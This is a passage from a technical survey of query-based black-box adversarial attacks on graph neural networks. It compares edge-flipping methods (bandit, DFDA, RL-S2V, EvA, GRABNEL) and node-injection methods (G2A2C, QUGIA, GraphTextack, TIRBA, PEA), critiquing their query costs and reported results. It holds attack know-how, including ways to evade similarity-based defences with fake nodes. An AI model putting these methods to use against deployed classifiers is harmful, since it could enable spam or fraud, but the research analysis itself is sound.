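The simplest zeroth-order estimate changes one entry at a time. Let $s$ record which of a target's $N$ possible edges the attacker has flipped, let $L(s)$ be the loss computed from the victim's scores, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The finite difference for edge $i$ is

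$$\hat g_i=\frac{L(s+\mu e_i)-L(s)}{\mu}.$$

One query gives $L(s)$ and each edge needs one more, so the whole gradient takes $N+1$ queries. A central difference, which steps both forwards and backwards from $s$, takes $2N$.

Attacks on images use a small step size $\mu$, but a victim that accepts only ordinary graphs can't evaluate a fraction of an edge. The attacker has to use $\mu=1$, so $\hat g_i$ is the exact effect of the flip and avoids the error that comes from using gradients on edges that are either present or absent. Central differences no longer make sense, because they need a step in both directions and a missing edge can only be added.

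The drawback is the number of queries. A paper in Cora can be paired with 2,707 others, so ranking all its edge flips takes 2,708 queries. Choosing five flips one at a time, with a new ranking for each, takes about 13,500. The attacker could instead take the top five from the first ranking, but that ignores how the flips affect one another.

### A bandit attack with one query per step

*Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) describes an attack that uses one query per step, regardless of how many edges are possible. It treats the attack as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler chooses a machine and sees only that machine's payout. Here each choice is a set of edge flips, and the payout comes from the victim's scores. The attacker knows the target's links but needs neither training data nor the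 victim's parameters.

The attack minimises the target's margin, with a floor so that it doesn't keep pushing after a clear error. It stores a vector $v$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each possible edge, starting at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ of length 1 and compute $v+\delta u$, where $\delta$ is small.
2. Flip the $B$ edges with the largest values, where $B$ is the perturbation budget.
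3. Query the victim and compute the loss $L$.
4. Update $v\leftarrow\Pi\left(v-\eta\,\frac N\delta L\,u\right)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ enforces the limits on the number and total cost of flips.

Step 4 relies on a one-point estimator, which recovers a gradient from single values of the loss:

$$\nabla\hat L(s)=\mathbb E_u\left[\frac N\delta\,L(s+\delta u)\,u\right].$$

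Here $\hat L$ is a slightly smoothed version of the loss. With one edge, $u$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and averaging the two cases gives the central difference $\frac{L(s+\delta)-L(s-\delta)}{2\delta}$.

The estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far off. Suppose the loss is 0.5, its slope is $-0.1$ and $\delta$ is 0.1. Each estimate is then either $4.9$ or $-5.1$, about 50 times the size of the slope. Averaging would take around 2,500 queries to bring the typical error down to the size of the slope, whereas subtracting one loss from the other gives the slope with two queries.

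Rounding is a further problem because the victim scores the rounded graph rather than $v+\delta u$. The published settings make this severe. For node classification, Wang and colleagues set $\eta=10^{-4}$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, so on Cora each update moves $v$ by about 270,000 times the loss. The projection then brings it back into a region less than one unit across. The result depends almost entirely on which $B$ entries of $u$ were the most negative, or the most positive if the loss was below zero. The next $\delta u$ is too small to change that selection. As printed, the algorithm therefore tests a nearly random set of $B$ edges at each query and keeps almost no information from earlier queries.

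With 50 queries and up to five flips, Wang and colleagues' bandit attack misled more than 80% of targets on three citation networks, and over 90% in some cases. The reinforcement-learning attack RL-S2V reached at most 80% and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for comparable success. On graphs made from images, the bandit attack succeeded about 60% of the time and RL-S2V less than 53%. The bandit attack also beat a random baseline. The printed settings do not explain this result, so the code may differ from the printed algorithm. Wang and colleagues compare the methods' computing time only by counting operations.

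### What the regret bound guarantees

Wang and colleagues also give the attack a theoretical guarantee. Regret is the total loss over $T$ queries minus the loss from using the best set of flips $s^*$ every time:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(s^t)\right]-T\,L(s^*)=O\left(\sqrt N\,T^{3/4}\right).$$

Dividing by $T$ gives an average regret of order $\sqrt N/T^{1/4}$, which approaches zero very slowly as queries accumulate. Ignoring constants, it reaches 1 only when $T^{1/4}=\sqrt N$, or $T=N^2$. For Cora's 2,708 nodes that is about 7.3 million queries, twice as many as needed to try every pair of flips at the target.

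At the 50 queries used in the experiments, the expression is about 20. A margin computed from probabilities lies between $-1$ and 1, so the average regret cannot exceed 2 and the bound adds no information. The number of queries needed for a given average regret grows with $N^2$, although Wang and colleagues take the factor $\sqrt N$ as a sign that the attack scales to large graphs.

The proof has problems of its own. It assumes a convex loss, which GNNs generally do not have. It also sets the step size to

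$$\eta=\delta\left(\frac{R}{N\sqrt T}-1\right),$$

where $R$ is the radius of a ball containing every permitted perturbation. With five flips, $R$ can be as small as $\sqrt5$, while $N\sqrt T$ is about 19,000 on Cora. The step size is therefore negative, and the attacker would move towards a higher margin. A much larger $R$ would make it positive, but the bound would then be too loose to mean anything. The case for the attack rests on its experiments.

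### Searching without a gradient

If nearly random sets of flips can mislead most targets, a direct search should also do well. *Derivative-free optimization adversarial attacks for graph convolutional networks* tests this with DFDA, an attack that uses standard optimisers for a soft-label search. These optimisers use only values of the loss. They propose flips and use the resulting scores to adjust their next proposals.

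DFDA's main design choice is to represent a perturbation as a list of the $\Delta$ nodes whose links to the target will change. This gives about $N^\Delta$ combinations, all within budget, whereas a yes-or-no entry for each of the $N$ possible edges would give $2^N$, nearly all over budget. DFDA queries three candidate perturbations in each iteration.

The table shows results for 50 Cora papers with five flips each. The search queried a trained GCN, and the success rate comes from a GCN retrained on the altered graph. The times are for a six-core laptop-class processor.

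| Iterations | Queries per target | Success rate | Time per target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 | 68% | 4 s |
| 25 | 75 | 82% | 7 s |
| 50 | 150 | 80% | 13 s |
| 100 | 300 | 94% | 22 s |
| 200 | 600 | 94% | 40 s |

The first 30 queries produce most of the attack's effect. Cora papers have four links on average, so five new links can easily outweigh the real ones. Since the graph has seven topics, most new links to randomly chosen papers connect to a different topic.

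It is less clear how much the choice of optimiser matters. The comparison used only one target, a test paper, which is too few to show that any of the others beats random search. Random search brought the margin down to $-0.67$, the genetic optimiser used in the later experiments to $-0.70$, and the other three to between $-0.65$ and $-0.75$.

With 100 iterations, DFDA had a higher average success rate than Nettack in 33 of 36 comparisons across three graphs and three victim models. On Cora with a plain GCN, Nettack was ahead with two flips (69% against 63%), but DFDA was ahead with eight (95% against 85%). The standard deviations were often 5 to 10 points, so many individual differences are uncertain. DFDA needed 300 queries per target but no training labels.

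### RL-S2V: learning which edges to flip

DFDA starts over for each target. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead trains an attacker, RL-S2V, that applies what it learns from one target to the next. The attacker chooses flips one at a time, seeing the partly altered graph at each step. After the last flip, it receives a reward of $+1$ if the victim's prediction is wrong and $-1$ if it is right, so it needs only the victim's hard labels.

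The attacker learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the best final reward it can expect after making flip $a$ in graph $s$. Q-learning fits this function to the rule

$$Q(s,a)=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the graph after the flip and $r$ is zero until the end. The rule passes the final reward back to earlier flips. If two flips cause an error together but neither does so alone, the first still earns a high value because a winning second flip exists. A greedy attack that measures one flip at a time could miss that pair.

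Scoring every pair of nodes would be slow, so RL-S2V chooses an edge in two steps. One function scores each node as a possible first endpoint, and another scores the possible partners for the chosen node. In a graph of 100 nodes, this takes about 200 scores instead of 4,950. Both functions are GNNs, so the trained attacker can work on graphs of other shapes.

Dai and colleagues also introduced two simpler attacks. GradArgmax is a white-box gradient attack much like FGA. GeneticAlg keeps a population of 100 altered graphs, selects those with the highest loss, combines their edge flips and randomly changes some of the edges' endpoints. It runs for ten rounds, so it makes roughly 1,000 soft-label queries.

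They tested all three on synthetic graphs with one, two or three connected components, where the victim had to count the components. Attackers could not change the true count. The table gives the accuracy of a victim with three rounds of message passing, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | 15–20 nodes | 40–50 nodes | 90–100 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.2% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
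| One random change | 92.3% | 78.6% | 74.1% |
| GradArgmax | 64.6% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| GeneticAlg | 39.1% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| RL-S2V | 41.9% | 59.2% | 64.1% |

GeneticAlg beat RL-S2V by 0.6 to 7 points in all 12 combinations of graph size and victim, but it had the advantage of seeing the victim's scores, while RL-S2V saw only the predicted classes. Both usually beat the gradient-based attack. Dai and colleagues suggest that pooling the nodes into one prediction spreads the gradient so evenly that most edges have similar values.

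In node classification, the attacker could delete one edge within two links of the target, which left few enough options to try them all. On Cora, exhaustive search reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 70.7%, while the three attacks reduced it to 71.2% or 71.3%. On the other three graphs, they came within about 1.2 points of the exhaustive result. All three attacks find good deletions, but the test is so easy that it doesn't distinguish between them.

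RL-S2V's advantage appears on targets it has not queried. On a second set of Cora papers, the trained attacker lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0% without querying the victim. A random deletion lowered it to 78.4% and the best possible deletion to 70.8%, so RL-S2V did just over half the possible damage. On a transaction network of 2.4 million nodes, it did about nine tenths, though accuracy could fall by only three points.

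Training is slow, though Dai and colleagues do not report how long it took. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues reran the attack on the smallest synthetic graphs, with one flip allowed, in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021). It took about 1.5 hours with a graphics card and 12 hours without. For a few targets of that size, trying every flip would be faster. Training makes sense when there are many targets and the attacker cannot query the victim about all of them. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to add nodes, as in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026).

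### A better genetic search

For several years GeneticAlg was mainly a baseline. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, argue that its weakness came from design choices, not genetic search itself. EvA attacks many nodes at once. Its two main changes are that it scores each candidate by the victim's accuracy on the attacked nodes instead of by cross-entropy, and that it directs random mutations towards edges that touch nodes the victim still classifies correctly.

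The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% before the attack. Budgets are shares of the edges touching the attacked nodes.

| Attack | 5% budget | 10% budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic search with cross-entropy | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| The same with directed changes | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| The same with accuracy as the score, undirected | 54.0% | 48.3% |
| EvA (both changes) | 53.0% | 42.0% |
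| PR-BCD, with the victim's parameters | 66.5% | 58.5% |

The choice of objective matters most in EvA, and the better objective, accuracy, needs less from the victim. Accuracy depends only on predicted classes, so EvA can attack a group of nodes with hard labels. One query returns classes for about 280 attacked nodes, and some are usually close enough to the decision boundary for a few edge flips to change their predicted class. With a single target, accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so almost all candidates look equally bad. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore switch to a margin loss for single targets, which requires the victim's class scores.

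EvA also beat a white-box gradient attack, by 13 to 17 points. One reason is that a gradient estimates the effect of each flip separately, while a genetic search evaluates whole sets of flips. In single-target attacks, PR-BCD did better with one flip and EvA with two or more. With up to ten flips per target on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues conclude that an attack that estimates gradients, such as the one by Mu and colleagues, can at best match PR-BCD, which uses exact gradients. This is a fair point about attacks that estimate the victim's own gradient, but it applies less clearly to Mu and colleagues' method, which estimates how the distance to the decision boundary changes and measures that distance using whole edge flips.

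EvA is a strong attack but needs many queries. With its default population of 1,024 and 500 rounds, it evaluates about 512,000 altered graphs, or roughly 1,800 per attacked node on Cora-ML. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some settings. Computing time is less of a problem when the attacker runs the victim locally. On PubMed, EvA performed about as well as PR-BCD when both had less than a minute, and it kept improving with more time while PR-BCD did not. EvA stores each candidate as a list of flips, so memory for the population grows with the budget rather than with $N^2$, though evaluating many altered graphs at once takes more memory.

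Larger graphs still make the search harder. On OGB-arXiv with a 5% budget, EvA lowered accuracy only to 65.2%. Splitting the attacked nodes into groups and attacking each in turn lowered it to 51.6%. Splitting also made PR-BCD much stronger, so part of that gain comes from dividing the problem.

### GRABNEL: predicting the next answer

A genetic search wastes queries on many candidates that could have been predicted to be poor. Wan and colleagues reduce this waste with GRABNEL, a soft-label attack on graph classifiers. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past answers and chooses the next query from that model's predictions.

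GRABNEL turns each altered graph into a list of numbers for the model using Weisfeiler–Lehman features, which count the kinds of neighbourhood in a graph. Each node starts with a label, and each round gives it a new one determined by its own label and those of its neighbours. The features are the number of nodes with each label. For example, suppose three nodes are connected in a row and start with the same label. After one round, the two end nodes share a label because each has one neighbour, and the middle node has a different label because it has two. The counts are 2 for the end nodes' label and 1 for the middle node's. Adding an edge between the end nodes gives every node two neighbours, so the counts become 0 and 3.

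A Bayesian linear regression then predicts the attack loss, which is the negated margin, from these counts:

$$L(G')=\alpha^\top\phi(G')+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\phi(G')$ holds the counts for the altered graph $G'$ and $\alpha$ their weights. There may be more counts than queries, so the model keeps each weight close to zero unless the query results indicate otherwise. For any untested graph, it gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty.

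GRABNEL chooses queries by expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the highest loss so far, counting failures as zero. Suppose the highest loss so far is $-0.2$. One candidate has a predicted loss of $-0.3$ with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has $-0.5$ with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has a lower predicted loss, but its expected improvement is 0.084, compared with 0.0004 for the first, because its larger standard deviation gives it a real chance of a much higher loss.

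The attack adds one flip at a time:

1. Query a few random graphs that differ from the current one by a single flip.
2. Fit the regression to their losses.
3. Search for the flips with the highest expected improvement. This uses the fitted model and no queries.
4. Query the best candidates, add the answers to the data and refit.
5. When this stage's share of the query budget runs out, keep the flip that raised the loss most and begin the next stage. Stop as soon as the class changes.

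Later stages can undo earlier flips.

The regression differs from the surrogate GNNs in Nettack or Metattack. It predicts the loss for altered versions of one graph instead of classifying, and the attacker never differentiates it. It needs no training labels, and its errors are easier to correct because every query tests its predictions. But the attacker has to fit a new regression for each target, while they can use the same surrogate GNN against many.

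Wan and colleagues allowed $0.03n^2$ flips for a graph with $n$ nodes, and 40 queries per permitted flip, up to 20,000. For an average protein graph, with 39 nodes and 73 edges, that is about 46 flips and 1,800 queries. The table shows a GCN's accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | IMDB-M | PROTEINS | COLLAB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.5% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Random sets of flips | 47.4% | 19.5% | 67.0% |
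| GeneticAlg | 47.8% | 14.9% | 58.6% |
| White-box gradient | 39.3% | 50.6% | 36.7% |
| Random search, one flip at a time | 46.2% | 10.1% | 49.8% |
| GRABNEL | 45.2% | 10.8% | 35.4% |

The attacks targeted only correctly classified graphs, so GRABNEL's success rates were about 10%, 85% and 56%. It beat the gradient attack clearly on PROTEINS and slightly on COLLAB, but did not beat it on IMDB-M.

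Much of the improvement comes from adding flips one at a time. Random search that did this matched GRABNEL on PROTEINS without a fitted model. The model helped more on COLLAB, where graphs are larger, and with tighter budgets. With a tenth of the flips on PROTEINS, GRABNEL reduced accuracy to 26.4% and random search reduced it to 32.1%. With a thirtieth, GRABNEL reduced it to 52.6% and random search to 60.5%.

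The query budget is also generous for small graphs. It is $1.2n^2$, while a graph has only about $0.5n^2$ node pairs, so an attacker could test every single-edge flip twice. On the synthetic graphs from Dai and colleagues, GRABNEL was allowed up to 100 queries for one flip and needed far fewer in total than RL-S2V, counting the queries used to train RL-S2V. Random search with 400 queries also did well there, as expected, since each graph has at most 190 pairs to choose from.

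The fitted model takes time to update and search. An attack on an IMDB-M graph usually took less than a minute on a shared server, but one on a COLLAB graph took about an hour on average. The experiment on the synthetic graphs took 30 minutes to an hour without a graphics card, while RL-S2V took 12 hours. On small graphs, converting lists of flips into graph objects took most of the time, which better code could reduce.

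### How the query counts compare

The methods differ in what information they need from each query and in how their query counts grow. The counts below come from different tasks and budgets, so they describe typical use but can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Method | One query returns | Queries used or required | Growth with graph size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite differences | Scores | $N+1$ per ranking of one node's edges | Linear for one node, quadratic for all pairs |
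| Bandit attack | Scores | 50 per target | Chosen by the attacker; the bound needs $N^2$ |
| DFDA | Scores | 30 to 600 per target | Chosen by the attacker; about $N^\Delta$ candidates |
| RL-S2V | Class | Many in training, none for later targets | No known rule |
| GeneticAlg | Scores | About 1,000 per target | Chosen by the attacker |
| EvA, many targets | Classes of all attacked nodes | About 512,000 per attack | Chosen by the attacker; weaker on large graphs unless split |
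| GRABNEL | Scores | Up to 40 per permitted flip | Quadratic when the flip budget is a share of all pairs |

An attack that uses a fixed number of queries may not scale to larger graphs. Fifty queries with five flips each can test at most 250 of a Cora paper's 2,707 possible partners, and a far smaller share on OGB-arXiv. The attack can still succeed if harmful partners are common, as they are when the flip budget exceeds the target's number of links. Harmful partners are rarer when the budget is one or two flips and the target is well connected, so the attacker must learn more from each query. GRABNEL's results on PROTEINS fit this pattern, since it beat random search only when flips became scarce.

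## Query attacks that add new nodes

An attacker who cannot rewire other people's links may still be able to add nodes. This is called node injection, and it leaves every existing node, feature and link unchanged. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of spammers on a social network, who can open new accounts and link them to existing users. An attacker can similarly add fake products to a shop or bogus papers to a citation network.

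An attacker who adds a node to a social network may need a user to accept a friend request before the link exists. A query attack also needs predictions on a graph that already contains the new node. These are easy to get when the victim model classifies whole graphs that customers submit, but on a live network each trial requires creating or editing an account.

### Features as well as links

An attacker who adds a node must choose its features as well as its links, and there are usually far more ways to choose the features. A fake paper in Cora could contain any of 1,433 words, and there are about $5\times10^{44}$ ways to choose 20 of them.

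The two choices also affect each other. In one layer of a GCN, the new node's features reach the target with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_t\tilde d_v}$, where the degrees include self-links. If the target had four neighbours and the new node links only to it, this weight is $1/\sqrt{6\cdot2}=0.29$, while the target's own features have a weight of $1/6=0.17$. If the new node has ten links, its weight on the target drops to 0.12. Adding links therefore lets the new node reach more targets but weakens its influence on each.

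Ju and colleagues' G2A2C was an early attempt to choose both a new node's features and its links by querying the victim model. Like RL-S2V, it uses reinforcement learning. It generates the node's features, then adds links one at a time, and the reward for each link is the resulting rise in the victim's loss. With one new node and one link per target, it raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 18.4% to 36.3% on Cora and from 8.5% to 98.7% on a network of Reddit posts. The best surrogate-based attacks reached 29.5% on Cora and 94.6% on Reddit. The Reddit figure came from G-NIA, introduced in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which trains a reusable generator because optimising each new node separately takes too much computation.

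Ju and colleagues also tested how much the features matter by using Nettack to choose the links. Replacing random features with G2A2C's raised the misclassification rate from 24.3% to 27.4% on Cora and from 31.2% to 63.2% on Reddit. Reddit's features are continuous, while Cora's only record whether a word is present.

### Injection with hard labels

Zhou and colleagues' attack, written in 2022 and posted in 2023, restricts the search in the sign-gradient attack on graph classifiers to node pairs that include a new node. Adding $k$ nodes to a graph of $N$ therefore gives a $k\times N$ matrix of possible flips. The boundary distance and the objective stay the same, and the victim model still returns only a class.

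The attack fixes the new nodes' features at the start. On NCI1, for example, it draws atom types in proportion to their frequency in the molecule. It then links each new node to either a random node or the node with the most links, and searches for flips. The table shows results against GIN when new nodes are linked to the node with the most links, which usually worked slightly better. The budget is the number of new nodes as a share of the original ones.

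| Dataset | Success, 10% budget | Success, 15% budget | Average flips, 10% | Average flips, 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COIL | 50.4% | 63.9% | 13.5 | 11.6 |
| IMDB | 27.6% | 54.0% | 167.2 | 104.4 |
| NCI1 | 47.4% | 63.2% | 128.2 | 165.1 |

At the 10% budget, attaching the new nodes changed the class without any search in 35% of the successful attacks on COIL, 67% on IMDB and 31% on NCI1.

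Some of the figures are doubtful. The counts behind the 63.2% on NCI1 give only 52.4%. An average IMDB graph has about 20 nodes, so a 10% budget allows two new nodes with about 40 possible links to the rest of the graph, far fewer than 167. The successful attacks may have involved unusually large graphs, or the code may also have flipped links between existing nodes. The paper's conclusion does mention changes to edges "in the whole graph", which would defeat the purpose of injection.

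Zhou and colleagues report query counts only for a later version of their attack, which they tested on COIL and which gives the new nodes features unlike those of the best-connected node. With budgets of 10% to 20%, it succeeded on 51.6% to 71.5% of graphs and used 544 to 823 queries on average. Mu and colleagues' edge-flipping attack succeeded on 92% of COIL graphs with 1,622 queries, though its budget was on a different scale.

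### Copying the target's features

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes QUGIA, an evasion attack on the whole test set. QUGIA starts each new node as a copy of its target to get around defences that delete links between unlike nodes.

1. Choose the target with the most neighbours in the test set.
2. Link a new node to the target and to some of those neighbours, chosen at random.
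3. Give the new node the target's features.
4. Change $K$ of them. Each moves to whichever end of its permitted range is farther away, so an absent word becomes present and a present one becomes absent.
5. Query the victim and add up the margins of the nodes under attack, with a floor of $-0.05$ for each. Keep the change if the total falls.
6. Try another set of $K$ features, up to $T$ times, then move to the next target.

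Once the links are fixed, the attacker only has to search over features. QUGIA keeps a score for each feature and uses the scores to choose which ones to change. Early on it tries many new features, and later it mostly reuses those already in the best set. The scoring rule as printed credits a newly changed feature when the loss rises or stays level, although the attacker wants the loss to fall. The code may use a different rule.

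The copy is hard to filter out because it closely resembles the target. If the target is a paper containing 20 words and the copy contains the same 20 plus five more, they share 20 of 25 words, or 80%. The target's neighbours probably resemble the copy too, since they resemble the target.

The next table compares undefended models with models that prune or weaken links between unlike nodes. New nodes made up 5% of the graph. The figures are probably percentages of each model's accuracy before the attack. Liu and colleagues call them test accuracy, but values near 100% are too high for these datasets. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

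| Attack | Cora, undefended | Cora, defended | PubMed, undefended | PubMed, defended | OGB-arXiv, undefended | OGB-arXiv, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QUGIA | 81.5% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 76.5% |
| AGIA (surrogate gradients) | 92.0% | 98.1% | 92.4% | 99.4% | 88.1% | 99.0% |
| AGIA with a similarity term | 92.3% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 93.0% | 88.9% | 85.6% |
| G2A2C | 95.3% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 87.3% |

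The defences stopped plain AGIA almost completely but barely affected QUGIA. Adding a similarity term made AGIA more effective against defended models and somewhat less effective against undefended ones. QUGIA did better than both versions in every column, even though the surrogates had the same architecture as the victim. G2A2C did poorly here, but it is designed to attack one node at a time, and Liu and colleagues held it to QUGIA's query limit.

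These defences check only for dissimilar neighbours. A duplicate check might easily catch a near-copy of an existing account or paper, but the experiments did not include such a check.

The paper's main text gives only a cap of $T$ queries per new node, not a measured total. QUGIA needs class scores to compute the margins. It also uses the test nodes' true labels, though an attacker could substitute the victim's original predictions.

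### GraphTextack: evolving links and text

Many newer systems use a language model to turn each node's text into features, which a GNN then combines across links. In *GRAPHTEXTACK*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026) argue that attackers should choose text and links together for such models, and that surrogates cannot approximate the language model's features well. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) describes another text-based injection attack that does use a surrogate, trained on a small set of labelled test nodes.

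GraphTextack is a poisoning attack meant to lower accuracy across the graph. It adds one node at a time:

1. Create 30 candidates, each with a set of links and a class. The candidate's features come from an existing node of that class, and its number of links follows the graph's usual pattern.
2. Query the victim with each candidate in place and compute its fitness.
3. Keep the fittest candidates and combine pairs of them, taking some links from each parent and the class from one.
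4. Randomly change some links and classes.
5. Repeat for 50 generations, then add the best candidate to the graph.

The fitness of candidate $s$ is

$$F(s)=\alpha\,\Delta_{\mathrm{conf}}(s)+\beta\,\mathrm{PR}(s).$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{conf}}$ is the average change in the victim's confidence for nodes within two links of the new one. PR is the new node's PageRank, a measure of its centrality, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. The first term ignores direction, so a node that raises the victim's confidence in correct answers scores as highly as one that lowers it. The queries also go to an already trained model, so the fitness only indirectly predicts the effect of training the victim on the altered graph.

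Ma and colleagues compared GraphTextack with 12 other attacks. Three change the text of existing nodes (BERT-Attack, HotFlip and VIPER), and PR-BCD flips edges. The other eight add nodes: preferential attachment (which favours well-connected nodes), Nettack, particle swarm optimisation, TDGIA, AFGSM, G2A2C, GANI and WTGIA. Several of these were designed for other tasks and had to be adapted.

They report accuracy rather than success rates. In the table, the victim is One for All, a graph model with language-model features, and the attacks add new nodes equal to 5% of the graph.

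| Dataset | Clean accuracy | After GraphTextack | After the strongest rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 81.0% | 62.0% | 62.6% (Nettack) |
| PubMed | 71.7% | 42.1% | 43.1% (WTGIA) |
| WikiCS | 76.3% | 61.4% | 61.0% (WTGIA) |
| OGB-arXiv | 75.4% | 66.6% | 66.7% (G2A2C) |
| OGB-Products (sample) | 83.5% | 69.1% | 69.5% (GANI) |

Across three budgets, GraphTextack was the strongest attack in 12 of 15 comparisons, but its lead was never much more than two points. When the victim was a GCN using language-model features, it was the strongest in 14 of 25. Ma and colleagues tuned their own attack but ran the directly applicable rivals with their published settings, which could explain some of these small leads.

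Removing the confidence term shows how much the victim's scores contributed to the search, since PageRank can be computed without them. On Cora, removing it raised accuracy after the attack from 65.8% to 71.6% with 3% new nodes, but only from 62.0% to 63.5% with 5%, so the scores were more useful at the smaller budget.

### What the runtime comparison counts

Ma and colleagues also conclude that direct queries are computationally more efficient than surrogates. They base this on the average wall-clock time each attack took to produce one new node against One for All, on a machine with an Nvidia A40 graphics card. GraphTextack had the lowest average across the datasets, which they attribute to its avoiding surrogates and gradient-based optimisation.

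The paper does not specify whether these times include training the surrogates or running the victim model. The surrogates are trained only once, so the training time per added node would be small when the attacker adds many nodes, such as the 8,467 that a 5% budget allows on OGB-arXiv.

Victim inference could matter much more. With 30 candidates and 50 generations, GraphTextack evaluates about 1,500 graphs per new node, so timings that excluded the victim's response time would leave out much of the attack's computation. The timings may well include it, because the search has to wait for the scores. Ma and colleagues also note that stored answers can replace repeated queries. Their complexity formula includes the number of nodes whose predictions the attack needs, but not the computation required for each prediction.

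Even complete timings would not isolate the effect of querying, because the attacks also differ in other ways. G2A2C queries the victim, as GraphTextack does, while GANI runs a genetic search on a surrogate. A fairer test would run GraphTextack's search twice, once with the victim's scores and once with a surrogate's, and count all training and inference in both runs. Ma and colleagues do not report one.

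### TIRBA: learning features for each target

TIRBA, the July 2026 attack in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, develops G2A2C's approach. The state is the part of the graph around the target. The first action creates the new node's features, after which the attack links the node to the target and can choose further links if the budget allows. The reward is

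$$r_t=L(G'_{t+1})-L(G'_t),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy against the class the victim originally predicted and $G'_t$ is the graph at step $t$. A positive reward means that the victim has become less confident in its original answer. The attacker needs class scores to calculate this but not the true label.

One network selects actions and another estimates the future reward. Training makes actions more likely if they earn more than the estimate. To narrow the search over features, TIRBA finds the victim's second most likely class for the target and favours the average features of nodes in that class. On Cora and Citeseer, removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing either of its other two main components.

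The table shows a GCN's misclassification rate with one new node and one link per target.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.8% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random | 23.7% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| G2A2C | 33.1% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| PGD (gradient-based) | 48.0% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 69.2% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

TIRBA also had the highest rate in all 12 comparisons on three other architectures. On PubMed, random injection already did much of the damage.

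The paper presents TIRBA as a way to coordinate features and links, but its main comparison tests only the features, because each added node has one link, which always goes to the target.

The features may also be unrealistic, because the printed formula gives every feature a value between 0 and 1 and includes no rounding step. On Cora, a fake paper could then contain a fraction of every word, whereas G2A2C rounds its values to 0 or 1.

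The paper reports no query counts for training or attack and no running times. With one node and one link, each attempt takes one query, plus one for the target's original prediction, so the total depends mainly on the number of attempts. G2A2C was so slow that *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) ran it five times per dataset, and only three times on PubMed, instead of the usual ten, which suggests that such training can take a long time.

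### How many queries an injection needs

Kohli and Sikdar's own attack, PEA, uses a single query. The victim returns a matrix $Z$ of scores for all nodes, and the attacker calculates the new links directly:

$$A_v=\Delta\,u_1v^\top,$$

where $u_1$ is the main eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$, $v$ divides the links among the new nodes and $\Delta$ sets their total strength. The attacker then sets negative weights to zero. The new nodes can have empty features because they act as bridges that mix information between distant parts of the graph.

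With 5% new nodes on Cora, PEA lowered a linear GNN's accuracy by 41.6 points, but random link weights lowered it by 33.3. Both attacks need a victim model that accepts fractional link weights, and PEA typically links each new node to at least half the graph. A filter that removed links between unlike nodes reduced PEA's effect to 0.4 points, although Kohli and Sikdar gave the new nodes features taken from real nodes for that test. The filter also lowered accuracy on the clean graph by about three points.

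The four main attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | What the victim must return | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-label injection | The graph's predicted class | 544 to 823 per graph on COIL |
| QUGIA | Scores for the target and its neighbours | Up to $T$ per new node, no total given |
| GraphTextack | Scores for all nodes within two links of the new one | About 1,500 per new node |
| TIRBA | Scores for the target | One per attempt, number of attempts not given |

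GraphTextack has no individual targets, but with 5% new nodes it averages about 75 queries per existing node. That is roughly 200,000 queries on Cora and 12.7 million on OGB-arXiv, before any savings from reusing stored answers. If accuracy falls as much across the whole graph as it does on the test nodes, the attack makes about 400 queries per additional error on Cora and 850 on OGB-arXiv.

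## Whether attacks on a surrogate carry over to the victim

A surrogate attack succeeds only if the flips that mislead the surrogate also mislead the victim. Researchers who use surrogates expect this transfer because all GNNs draw on a node's neighbours. Advocates of query-based attacks reply that architectures combine neighbours differently, so an edge that misleads one model may barely affect another. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra make this argument about models that get their features from a language model, but on Cora the surrogate-based Nettack came within a point of their own attack.

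Nearly every published attack does some damage to a victim it was not computed on, but many transfer poorly compared with random flips or with an attack on the victim itself.

### Nettack's early evidence

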